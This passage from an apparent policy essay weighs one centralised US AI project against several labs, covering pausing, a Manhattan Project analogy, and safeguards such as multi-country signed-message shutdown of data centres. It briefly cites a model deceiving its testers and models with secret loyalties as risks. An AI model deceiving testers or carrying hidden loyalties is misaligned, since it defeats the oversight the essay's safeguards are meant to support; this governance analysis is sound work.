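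Readers also disagreed about whether a single project would sell its best models. One pointed out that a monopoly could charge far more than the models cost to run, which would give it a strong reason to sell them. Davidson and Hadshar thought it could make that money by selling weaker models and keep the best ones to strengthen its position.

### Pausing one project

One project is technically easier to stop than five, because fewer people have to agree. Researchers who see a worrying sign, such as a model that deceives its testers, can also study it without wondering what a competitor is doing. One reader thought a regulator would find this harder with separate laboratories, because most of the technical talent would stay in the companies. Another thought close oversight could still let the government pause all of them at once.

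A single project may be politically harder to stop. If the president justified it as the way to beat China, stopping would look like giving up, even if its lead were longer than the companies' had been. Officials would also have spent a lot of public money and would want results. Forethought therefore thinks centralising might make the United States less likely to pause at the crucial time, when AI is between human level and superintelligence.

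The Manhattan Project shows how a programme can outlast its original purpose. The United States built it largely out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that Germany had given up its own programme, and he left. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan gave the project a new purpose, and an AI project could probably be given one too.

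### Safeguards

Limiting what the project may do would reduce its power most directly. Forethought suggests that the project could be barred from buying advertisements, investing in media companies and lobbying, and that the law could restrict its right to make money. It would have to publish its risk analyses and information about its capabilities. If it did only pre-training and safety tests, and had to supply many companies on equal terms, it could not decide how customers used AI or charge them monopoly prices.

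These rules have the same weakness. Competing companies share their products to avoid losing business, but a project with no rivals shares its products only because the rules require it, and the officials who wrote the rules could change them. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that came close to solving this, and they asked what would stop a powerful project from ignoring its own limits.

Some safeguards would share control of the project with other bodies. Bostrom suggests a safeguard for companies in which data centres could run only while they kept receiving signed messages from a group of countries. If the data centres needed messages from at least three of six countries, any four could shut them down by refusing, but no three could. The same device could work for a public project, but the host government would have to accept a foreign veto over its most important technology, which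 seems very unlikely if it built the project to win a race. A domestic court or a committee of Congress could hold a similar power instead, but both depend on the government obeying them.

Tests for secret loyalties and better protection of model weights would be useful with either one project or several, so a government could start on them before choosing between the two. Davidson and Hadshar favour this kind of work because they think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the arrangements.

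| Effect | Follows from having only one project | Depends on its design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic race | No rival laboratory at home | Whether companies still race after pre-training |
| Finding a safe method | One organisation chooses which ideas to try | How many different approaches it funds |
| Theft | One set of defences, with everything behind it | Number of staff and how many can reach the weights |
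| China's response | Easier for China to see as a national effort | Stated aim, spending, and any offer of inspections |
| Power | No equal at home to expose or resist abuse | Ties to the president, outside audits, terms of access |
| Pausing | One organisation to stop | Who can order a pause, and what politicians have promised |

One reader gave a practical reason to work on the details of a project rather than on whether to centralise. A president and a few close advisers would decide whether to centralise, and outsiders would find them hard to influence. They would leave the details to less senior officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. The number of projects may also be harder to change afterwards. A government could split a merged project into several laboratories, but they would start with the same models and methods and might take years to develop different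 ideas.
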